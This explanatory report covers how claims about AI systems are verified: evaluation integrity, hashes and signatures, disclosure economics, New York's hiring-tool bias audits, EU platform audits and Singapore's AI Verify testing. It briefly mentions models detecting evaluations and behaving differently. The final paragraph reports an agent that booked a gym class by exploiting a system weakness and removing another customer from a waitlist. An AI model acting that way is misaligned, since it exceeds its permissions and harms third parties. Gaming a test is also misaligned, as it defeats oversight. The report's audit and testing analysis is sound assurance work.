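# Software checks and third-party audits of AI systems, and the incentives for verifiable disclosure

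## What it takes to check a claim about an AI system

Companies that build AI systems may make claims about how accurate a model is, what data it was trained on, how well its safeguards hold, or what staff do before a release. Customers, regulators, insurers and investors act on these claims but usually cannot confirm them. Two broad remedies are automated checks and third-party audits. An automated check is a test or proof that software carries out with little human judgement in each run. In a third-party audit, people who do not work for the developer examine a system or a company against stated criteria. Both aim at verifiable disclosure, which means disclosing information along with evidence that lets an outsider confirm it.

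Publishing everything would settle many of these questions, but developers have reasons not to, some of them good. A model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) would be very valuable to a thief, and a full list of the ways past a safeguard would help people get past it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes verification as the problem of demonstrating to one actor that another is complying with agreed rules, ideally while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

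### Integrity, validity and completeness

A developer might support the claim "this model refuses dangerous requests" by reporting that the model refused 990 of 1,000 requests in a safety test. An outsider who wants to rely on that figure has to establish its integrity, validity and completeness.

The figure has integrity if the stated test ran on the stated model and nobody altered the result. It can lack integrity without fraud, for example if the engineers tested last month's version, tested the model behind a filter that some customers can switch off, or copied a number from the wrong row.

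A test is valid if it measures the property that the claim is about. All 1,000 requests might have been blunt and in English, and the model might comply when the same request is part of a story. The scoring program might have counted every reply that contained an apology as a refusal. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

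The figure is complete if the developer left out nothing that would change the conclusion. The developer might have omitted five other sets of requests with worse scores, or there might be a whole kind of danger that nobody tested. Such omissions can ruin otherwise sound evidence. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-ten chance of passing any given test by luck. A single pass is then fairly good evidence that the model is safe. But a developer who runs ten independent tests of this kind on an unsafe model will get at least one pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the developer publishes only a pass, it is very weak evidence of safety, even though the test was run honestly and measured the right thing.

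Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about the most capable AI systems rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, shows whether its conclusions generalise, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

### Who can do the checking

The developer can answer all of these questions most easily because it has access to the weights, the logs and the people who ran the test, but it lacks credibility. Brundage and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a company's own statements may benefit from insider access but carry a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may avoid that conflict but often lack sufficient access. The conflict can also arise within the company, where managers with a launch date to meet may press a safety team to narrow its scope or sign off early.

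Software checks cost least when the question has an exact answer. A program can confirm that two files are identical, rerun a thousand requests every night for the price of the computing, and send an alert when a model's behaviour changes. It can also check material that outsiders may not see, if it runs inside sealed hardware or produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But someone has to decide which requests count as dangerous, and rerunning them more often does not improve that decision.

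Hired auditors are slower and more expensive than software checks, and who pays them is a problem of its own, but they can ask questions nobody wrote down beforehand. An auditor who interviews staff and reads internal records may notice that the test set omits an obvious danger, or learn of an evaluation that was left out of the published report. Auditors are therefore best used to check validity and completeness. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division of work. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's responses to outside users and changes in its configuration. People would review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals and after a major release or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

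Even a well-paid auditor cannot yet promise a complete audit. The same paper grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each can support. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

If a legislature has given it the power, a government agency can demand records and punish false statements, which neither a program nor a consultant can do. It also does not need the developer's fees. Agencies can test systems too, and Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. But the paper advises against relying entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and speed the work requires.

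### The programme of verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme of research and policy for checking developers' claims. The paper grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when technology companies were adopting non-binding ethics principles and outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them. It compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety.

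Their central term is the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement on whose likelihood people can bring evidence and argument to bear. The standard is looser than that of formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof of a technical property. Most claims about AI development will never reach certainty, and the authors ask only for more evidence than was typical in 2020. They sort the means into institutions, software and hardware:

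- Institutional mechanisms include third-party audits, exercises in which a team attacks the system on purpose, bounties for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software mechanisms include audit trails, methods for interpreting what a model is doing, and techniques that protect privacy during training.
- Hardware mechanisms include secure processors, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics, who otherwise could not repeat an industrial result.

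The paper states that not every important claim can be verified, and that verification does not by itself align a developer's incentives with the public interest. It assigns that task to governments and standards bodies.

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the start of the field to this 2020 paper. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification tools, so it has a stake in the subject, but its examples show where the technical work has gone. It wants developers to be able to prove that certain computers are only running models and not training them, that the model in service is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. These are mainly claims about integrity, and proving that the model in service passed an evaluation doesn't show that the evaluation was any good.

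### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Much of that technical work relies on a few ordinary cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. According to NIST, the US standards agency, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, or two different inputs that produce the same one. NIST also notes that changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. A developer can therefore publish the digest of a model's weights without revealing the weights, and an auditor who later receives a file can hash it to check whether it is the same model.

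A commitment uses a digest to fix the contents of a file before they are revealed. Before a safety test, the developer puts the questions and the pass mark into a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's digest. After the test, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the digest and compare it with the published one. The developer could not have swapped the questions, because it would have needed a second file with the same digest. The random string matters when the contents are easy to guess. Without it, if the file held only "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash both words and see which digest matched.

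A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer uses this key, which must be kept secret, to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature* entry, a signature provides authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, but not confidentiality, so it does not hide the signed content. Non-repudiation means that the signer cannot easily disown the signature later, and Chen, Moody and colleagues point out in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that the recipient can use it as evidence to a third party. An auditor can sign a report this way. A suitably built processor can also sign a record of the program and data it used, and this signed record is called attestation.

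A digital signature identifies the signer and exposes tampering, but it doesn't show that the signed statement is true. Its security also depends on the underlying mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with help from one of the company's models, that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme. The attack put no production system at risk, but a system for checking claims that has to last for years needs a way to replace its signatures.

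All of this helps with integrity but not validity. Commitments can also help a little with completeness. If a developer has to publish a commitment before running each test, outsiders can count the ones it never opened and ask why. This doesn't reveal tests that the developer ran without publishing a commitment.

### Why a developer would prove anything

Proving a claim about an AI system takes money and effort, but a developer can make the claim without proof. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower expense. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after the slang for a bad used car.

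There is also an argument in economic theory that the problem should solve itself. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty.

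Economists call this process unravelling. In AI, it starts with the developer that has the best safety results. If it stayed silent, buyers would pay it only an average price, so it discloses. The average among the silent developers then drops, which gives the next best developer a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. This does not require competition between sellers, since Grossman proved the result for a monopolist. By this reasoning, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing if lying is already illegal.

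Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

These results hold only if a third party can check the seller's statement at negligible cost, a condition that is harder to meet with AI. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who declares, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which he says nobody can verify because nobody has settled what "best" means. The claim "this model is safe" has the same problem of validity, and so does "this model refuses dangerous requests" until someone specifies the list of requests.

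Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify both each piece of data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Without the second check, the buyer cannot tell a full report from a selective one. Milgrom also shows that when the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer infers that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. That is probably the right way to read a table of benchmark scores. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that developers can be selective about what they include in model cards, the documents in which they describe their models.

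### What proof costs and how buyers read silence

To make the remaining assumptions easier to judge, suppose each developer's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and proving one's quality costs c. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces models of this kind to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), and gives the general condition for equilibrium, that the price a silent seller receives must equal the average quality of the sellers who stay silent.

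Suppose every developer below some quality threshold t stays silent. Buyers pay these developers their average quality, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same whether it stays silent or pays c to prove its quality, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If proof costs 10, the bottom 20% of developers stay silent. If it costs 40, the bottom 80% do, including many good ones. A developer of quality 75, for example, stays silent and earns 40, because proving its quality would leave it with 35. If proof costs 50 or more, no developer proves its quality.

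Grossman suggests that when proof is too expensive, the seller can offer a warranty against some failure that everyone can observe, as when a lawyer takes a fee that depends on winning. A generous warranty is costly for a seller who knows the product is poor, and a buyer with full cover no longer needs to know the product's quality.

Disclosure can also fail when proof is free, because a seller may have no information and be unable to prove that it has none. Bertomeu and colleagues credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with this case. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent developer scored badly, so a developer that scored below about 41 can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from those that never ran the test.

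Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can still lead to full disclosure despite a fixed cost if very bad outcomes are frequent enough, since extreme losses make even a costly disclosure worthwhile. The example above cannot produce this effect because quality in it never falls below zero. Bertomeu and colleagues also argue that a firm usually knows its own cost of disclosure better than outsiders do, and their data on managers' earnings forecasts fit that view. An AI developer may therefore stay silent because its result is bad, or because it could not prove a good result without exposing a trade secret.

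The discussion so far has assumed that buyers reason flawlessly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people behave in a laboratory game where a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely tracked how much they withheld, so withholding looks like a reasonable response to receivers who trust too much. The excess trust appeared when receivers got no repeated feedback. Buyers of AI systems are probably in that position, since nobody tells them afterwards what an unpublished test found. Professional purchasing teams might do better than the laboratory participants, but the experiment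 cannot show whether they would.

Suppose buyers in the worked example assume that every silent developer is of average quality, and so pay 50. Proving its quality is then worthwhile for a developer only if that quality is above 50 + c.

| Cost of proof | Silent, if buyers read silence correctly | Silent, if buyers assume the silent are average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% |

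In this example, cheaper proof and more attentive buyers each reduce the share of developers who stay silent, and each has a larger effect when combined with the other. Cutting the cost of proof from 40 to 10 lowers that share by 30 percentage points when buyers are inattentive and by 60 when they are attentive. Teaching buyers to suspect silence lowers it by 10 points when proof costs 40 and by 40 points when proof costs 10. With inattentive buyers, half of all developers stay silent even when proof is free, so better cryptography alone cannot lower the share below half.

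Buyers who receive good information may also fail to act on it. Erlei and colleagues simulated a market in which participants worked through three tasks over ten rounds and could delegate a decision to one of a pool of AI systems, some of them bad. Some participants saw no information about the systems, some saw each system's accuracy, and some saw both its accuracy and the quality of its data. Seeing accuracy alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although the benefit shrank where bad systems dominated the market. The group that saw both avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time and gave up around 20% of what full delegation would have earned.

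## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use software to screen applicants for jobs in the city to have that software independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes this as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

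### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, in the city. Such a tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. The duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease these tools from the companies that develop them.

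The employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor, who neither works for nor has a financial interest in the employer or the developer, has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days beforehand, it must tell candidates who live in the city that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

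A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They add that the law is unclear about whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 48 of 120 from another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample in place of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race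 or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the audit is recent and the summary is public, though other discrimination law still applies. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and the city's law doesn't refer to it.

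Impact ratios are unreliable for small groups. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, giving them a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up about 0.7%. This exclusion is statistically defensible, but it means an employer could lawfully publish the audit without the only ratio below 0.8. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

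### What the auditor adds

The calculation itself is simple division, such as 0.30 by 0.40, which anyone can do in a spreadsheet. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to streamline compliance with the law. They ran into problems with data requirements, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data. A human auditor could be useful on these problems by asking where the numbers came from and whether they describe the tool as the employer uses it. The rules do little to make the auditor ask. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave open how the auditor should access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

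The published audits suggest that many auditors added little. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Some contained arithmetic errors, such as a selection rate that did not match the counts in the same table. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the city's definition requires. This mostly happened because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. Software is best at this kind of check, and a program would have caught both problems.

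The choice of data matters more. An auditor may use invented test data if the employer has too little history with the tool, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one of them, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the impact ratios did not measure anything about the hiring tool. Most reports used real applicants, but the rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit.

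The audits are also too narrow in scope. They compare how often each group scores above the median, but few employers hire everyone above it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit will report a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.25. An audit can therefore follow the rules and still lack validity, because it misses the disparity that matters to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and account for the cut-offs employers use.

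The rules require auditors to count applicants who never stated their race or sex, but not to estimate how those applicants might change the result. Gerchick and colleagues made that estimate. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

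In the example above, the tool selected 30 of the group's 100 applicants. If another 20 applicants of unknown background all belonged to that group and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 30/120, or 25%, and its impact ratio about 0.63. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 50/120, or about 42%, which is higher than the comparison group's rate.

Some demographic data was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with unknown demographics than known. Where the calculation was possible, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a published audit to leave out. One auditor declared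 that tools had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had missing data. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added employers from a pilot study and the country's top 100 internship providers. Removing employers far from New York left 511, and the researchers drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

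They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer with no audit on its website isn't necessarily breaking the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be withholding a finished audit, or may have posted one where nobody would look. It may also have sent its notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

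The cause is mostly how the law defines a covered tool. Whether an employer has to commission an audit depends on how much weight it gives the software's score, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a hiring manager gives a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

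The sample is limited because employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and because the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants. Still, Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software at over 98%. The law does not cover all of that software, but the gap is hard to explain by poor searching alone.

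Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. An audit with an impact ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wants to sue, or for the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see breaking the city's law as less risky than publishing such an audit. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below that level.

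Selective publication would explain that contrast, though the study can't prove it. The results look less flattering in the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures measure different things, since an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8. Even so, many employers evidently publish unfavourable numbers.

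Unravelling requires applicants to assume the worst when they find no audit. They can't safely do so, because the employer may have no tool to audit. Making disclosure compulsory doesn't fix this if the employer decides whether the obligation applies.

Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how much weight employers give them, and collecting all audits in a common repository. They also see some benefit in the current law, because it forces employers to measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

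### How the city enforced the law

If outsiders can't tell who is breaking the law, the job of finding out falls to the city, which can demand records but has seldom tried. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told a city council committee that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). It had received no new money for the work when the law passed. Mayuga also reported few complaints and described an "education-first approach".

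In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state's auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's policies and placed test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. The auditors also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law.

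The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, 75% of the test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants who can't tell whether a tool has assessed them are also unlikely to complain.

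The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has adjudicated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the comparison shows how poorly the city reviewed published audits but doesn't show how many employers had no audit.

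The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. By Timko and Schmidt's count, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor compliance with the yearly audit requirement, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. The state's auditors concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

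The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) warned companies about him in April 2026. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department had a bigger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, but algorithmic decision-making is one of several priorities for the department, along with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The extra staff would make it easier to look for missing audits without waiting for complaints, if the department chooses to. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study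 of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The European Union asks far more of its auditors. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, which include assessing the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content, and taking reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

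The EU's Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's difficulties. The European Commission names the platforms the law covers, so a missing audit is immediately apparent. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. The auditor must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

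The weak point is the standard the auditor applies. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform's measures against a systemic risk are reasonable, whereas they should calculate the same impact ratio from the same hiring records. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The Commission receives the full report, but the company may remove confidential material from the published version, so readers outside government will find it hard to check the auditor's judgement.

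## Singapore's free testing software, AI Verify

Singapore's government offered companies free testing software and let them decide whether to use it and whom to tell about the results, whereas New York ordered employers to commission audits. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, developed the software, AI Verify, in consultation with companies such as Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. IMDA launched an early version for an international pilot on 25 May 2022, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

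The government did not expect voluntary self-assessment to be enough. *Singapore AI Verify*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, calls it "a start" and argues that, as AI spreads, the industry will have to make its claims about responsible AI verifiable. The government has since made AI Verify's code open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, to look after it.

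### One run of the toolkit

AI Verify combines a framework, which sets out what a responsible company should be able to show, with a toolkit that runs tests and assembles a report. The National Law Review's *Singapore open sources world's first AI governance testing framework and toolkit* lists the framework's eleven principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth and wellbeing.

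Suppose a bank wants to test a model that decides which loan applications to approve. The bank first chooses what the report should contain, perhaps by picking a ready-made template, which determines the tests and questions that follow. It then supplies a file containing the model, one or more sets of test data, and settings for each test, such as which column of the data records an applicant's sex. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes the tests as black-box, meaning the software feeds data into the model and examines the output without looking at how the model works inside.

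The toolkit tests models for fairness, explainability and robustness. If a model decides loan applications, a fairness test might compare how often it rejects men and women who would have repaid. An explainability test might estimate how much income or age contributed to its decisions, and a robustness test might alter the applications slightly and count how many decisions change.

The bank's staff must answer the remaining questions themselves. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation sets out outcomes, processes and evidence. Under human oversight, for example, the bank might state that a loan officer can overrule the model, and cite a written procedure as evidence. Compliance staff can complete these "process checks" while engineers run the tests, and the toolkit then combines the results in one report. The report might show the fairness results as a bar chart and how well the system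 meets the safety criteria as a pie chart. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) lists developers, management and business partners as the report's readers in *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*.

| Part of the run | Where it comes from | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model file, test data, settings | The company chooses them | Self-declaration |
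| Fairness, explainability and robustness results | The toolkit computes them | Automated check |
| Answers to process checks | Staff write them and cite documents | Self-declaration |
| Final report | The toolkit assembles it | A mixture of both |

AI Verify has computed tests for only three of its eleven principles, so for most of them the report relies on the company's own account. A pie chart of process checks may only show how many questions the company answered favourably, even though it looks as exact as a bar chart of error rates.

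Even when the toolkit's calculations are correct, a business partner who receives the report has to trust the bank that ran the tests. The toolkit runs on the bank's own computers, so the bank doesn't have to show its model or customer data to anyone. But the partner can't tell from the report whether the tested model is the one in service, or whether the bank tried several sets of data and kept the most flattering result.

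An outside auditor could close some of these gaps by choosing the data and inspecting the documents. The AI Verify Foundation lists external auditors among the framework's intended users, and its *AI Verify Primer* (2023) offers "self or independent assessment", but the company decides which to use.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The toolkit's computed tests suit models that sort cases into categories, such as "approve" and "reject", but are little help with a chatbot, whose answers can be wrong in many ways. For applications built on large language models (LLMs), the foundation offers a second open-source tool, Project Moonshot. In February 2025 it also began a pilot to learn how specialist firms test such applications.

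The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which 17 deployers (organisations that had put an application into use or were selling it to others) worked with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot, and a program that drafted emails to a bank's wealthy clients.

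The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The pilot excluded checks on whether a company had followed proper processes, which make up much of AI Verify. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, since a deployer and its tester could keep a bad result private.

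Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, chosen for 15 of the 17 applications, followed by breaches of sector rules and unsafe content, chosen for nine each. The testers then had to quantify each risk. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Fairly AI tested a tool for screening job candidates by calculating impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, the same figures that New York requires.

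Most pairings needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, although a few needed hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test took much of that time. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running the tests "the easy part" and said choosing them and interpreting the results was hard. Thirteen of the 17 pairings reported difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, while five reported trouble with confidentiality and five with technical access. Standard benchmarks were little help with questions such as whether a bank's assistant had quoted the bank's own documents correctly, and testers used them for only five applications. Even at Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, experts had to relabel the data before software could use it.

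The testers seem to have made little use of government software. Ten used their own proprietary platforms, and the others relied on custom scripts and libraries they already had.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. If the cases are a random sample of real use, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 uses (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only a 26% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 1,000. Testers who deliberately try to break an application can do better than random sampling. In an article within the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low, because 10,000 random prompts have only about a 63% chance of revealing such a failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

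### Where automatic scoring needed people

People can't read tens of thousands of chatbot answers, so most testers had another language model, an "LLM judge", score them using instructions on what counts as a good answer. The report's text lists 14 cases that used LLM judges and 13 that used human reviewers, but its table reverses the figures. Either way, most testers used both, and they often had people check whether the LLM judge's scores matched an expert's.

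Two examples in the report show how an LLM judge could apply a measure with perfect consistency and still produce a score without validity. The first is faithfulness, a common measure that compares an answer with the source documents. It can mean that the documents support everything in the answer, or only that they don't contradict it. An invented detail that the documents never mention would fail the first test but pass the second. The second example is a measure of summary quality that gives equal weight to every fact in the source. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well while omitting the number of polyps, which may be the one fact the doctor must have.

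Softserve, which tested the hospital's summarising tool, reduced its dependence on an LLM judge by checking an intermediate step. The tool extracts key facts from medical reports and then recommends how often to monitor the patient. Softserve compared the extracted facts with a list that a human expert had approved. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to find the correct recommendation. Ordinary Python scripts could do both comparisons. This approach takes more work and requires access to the application's internals, which an outsider testing only the final answers wouldn't have.

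### Starter kits, a sandbox and accredited testers

IMDA used the pilot's lessons to draft a guide to testing LLM applications, and consulted the public on it in mid-2025. The draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The final version, released in January 2026, covers five. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* describes baseline tests to run before launch, and advises companies on how much testing to do and what scores are good enough. Project Moonshot would gradually add tools for running these tests, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, a page from Singapore's Economic Development Board.

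A second kit followed on 14 October 2026 for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. A test that looked only at the outcome might have recorded a successful booking. Testers using the new kit therefore examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

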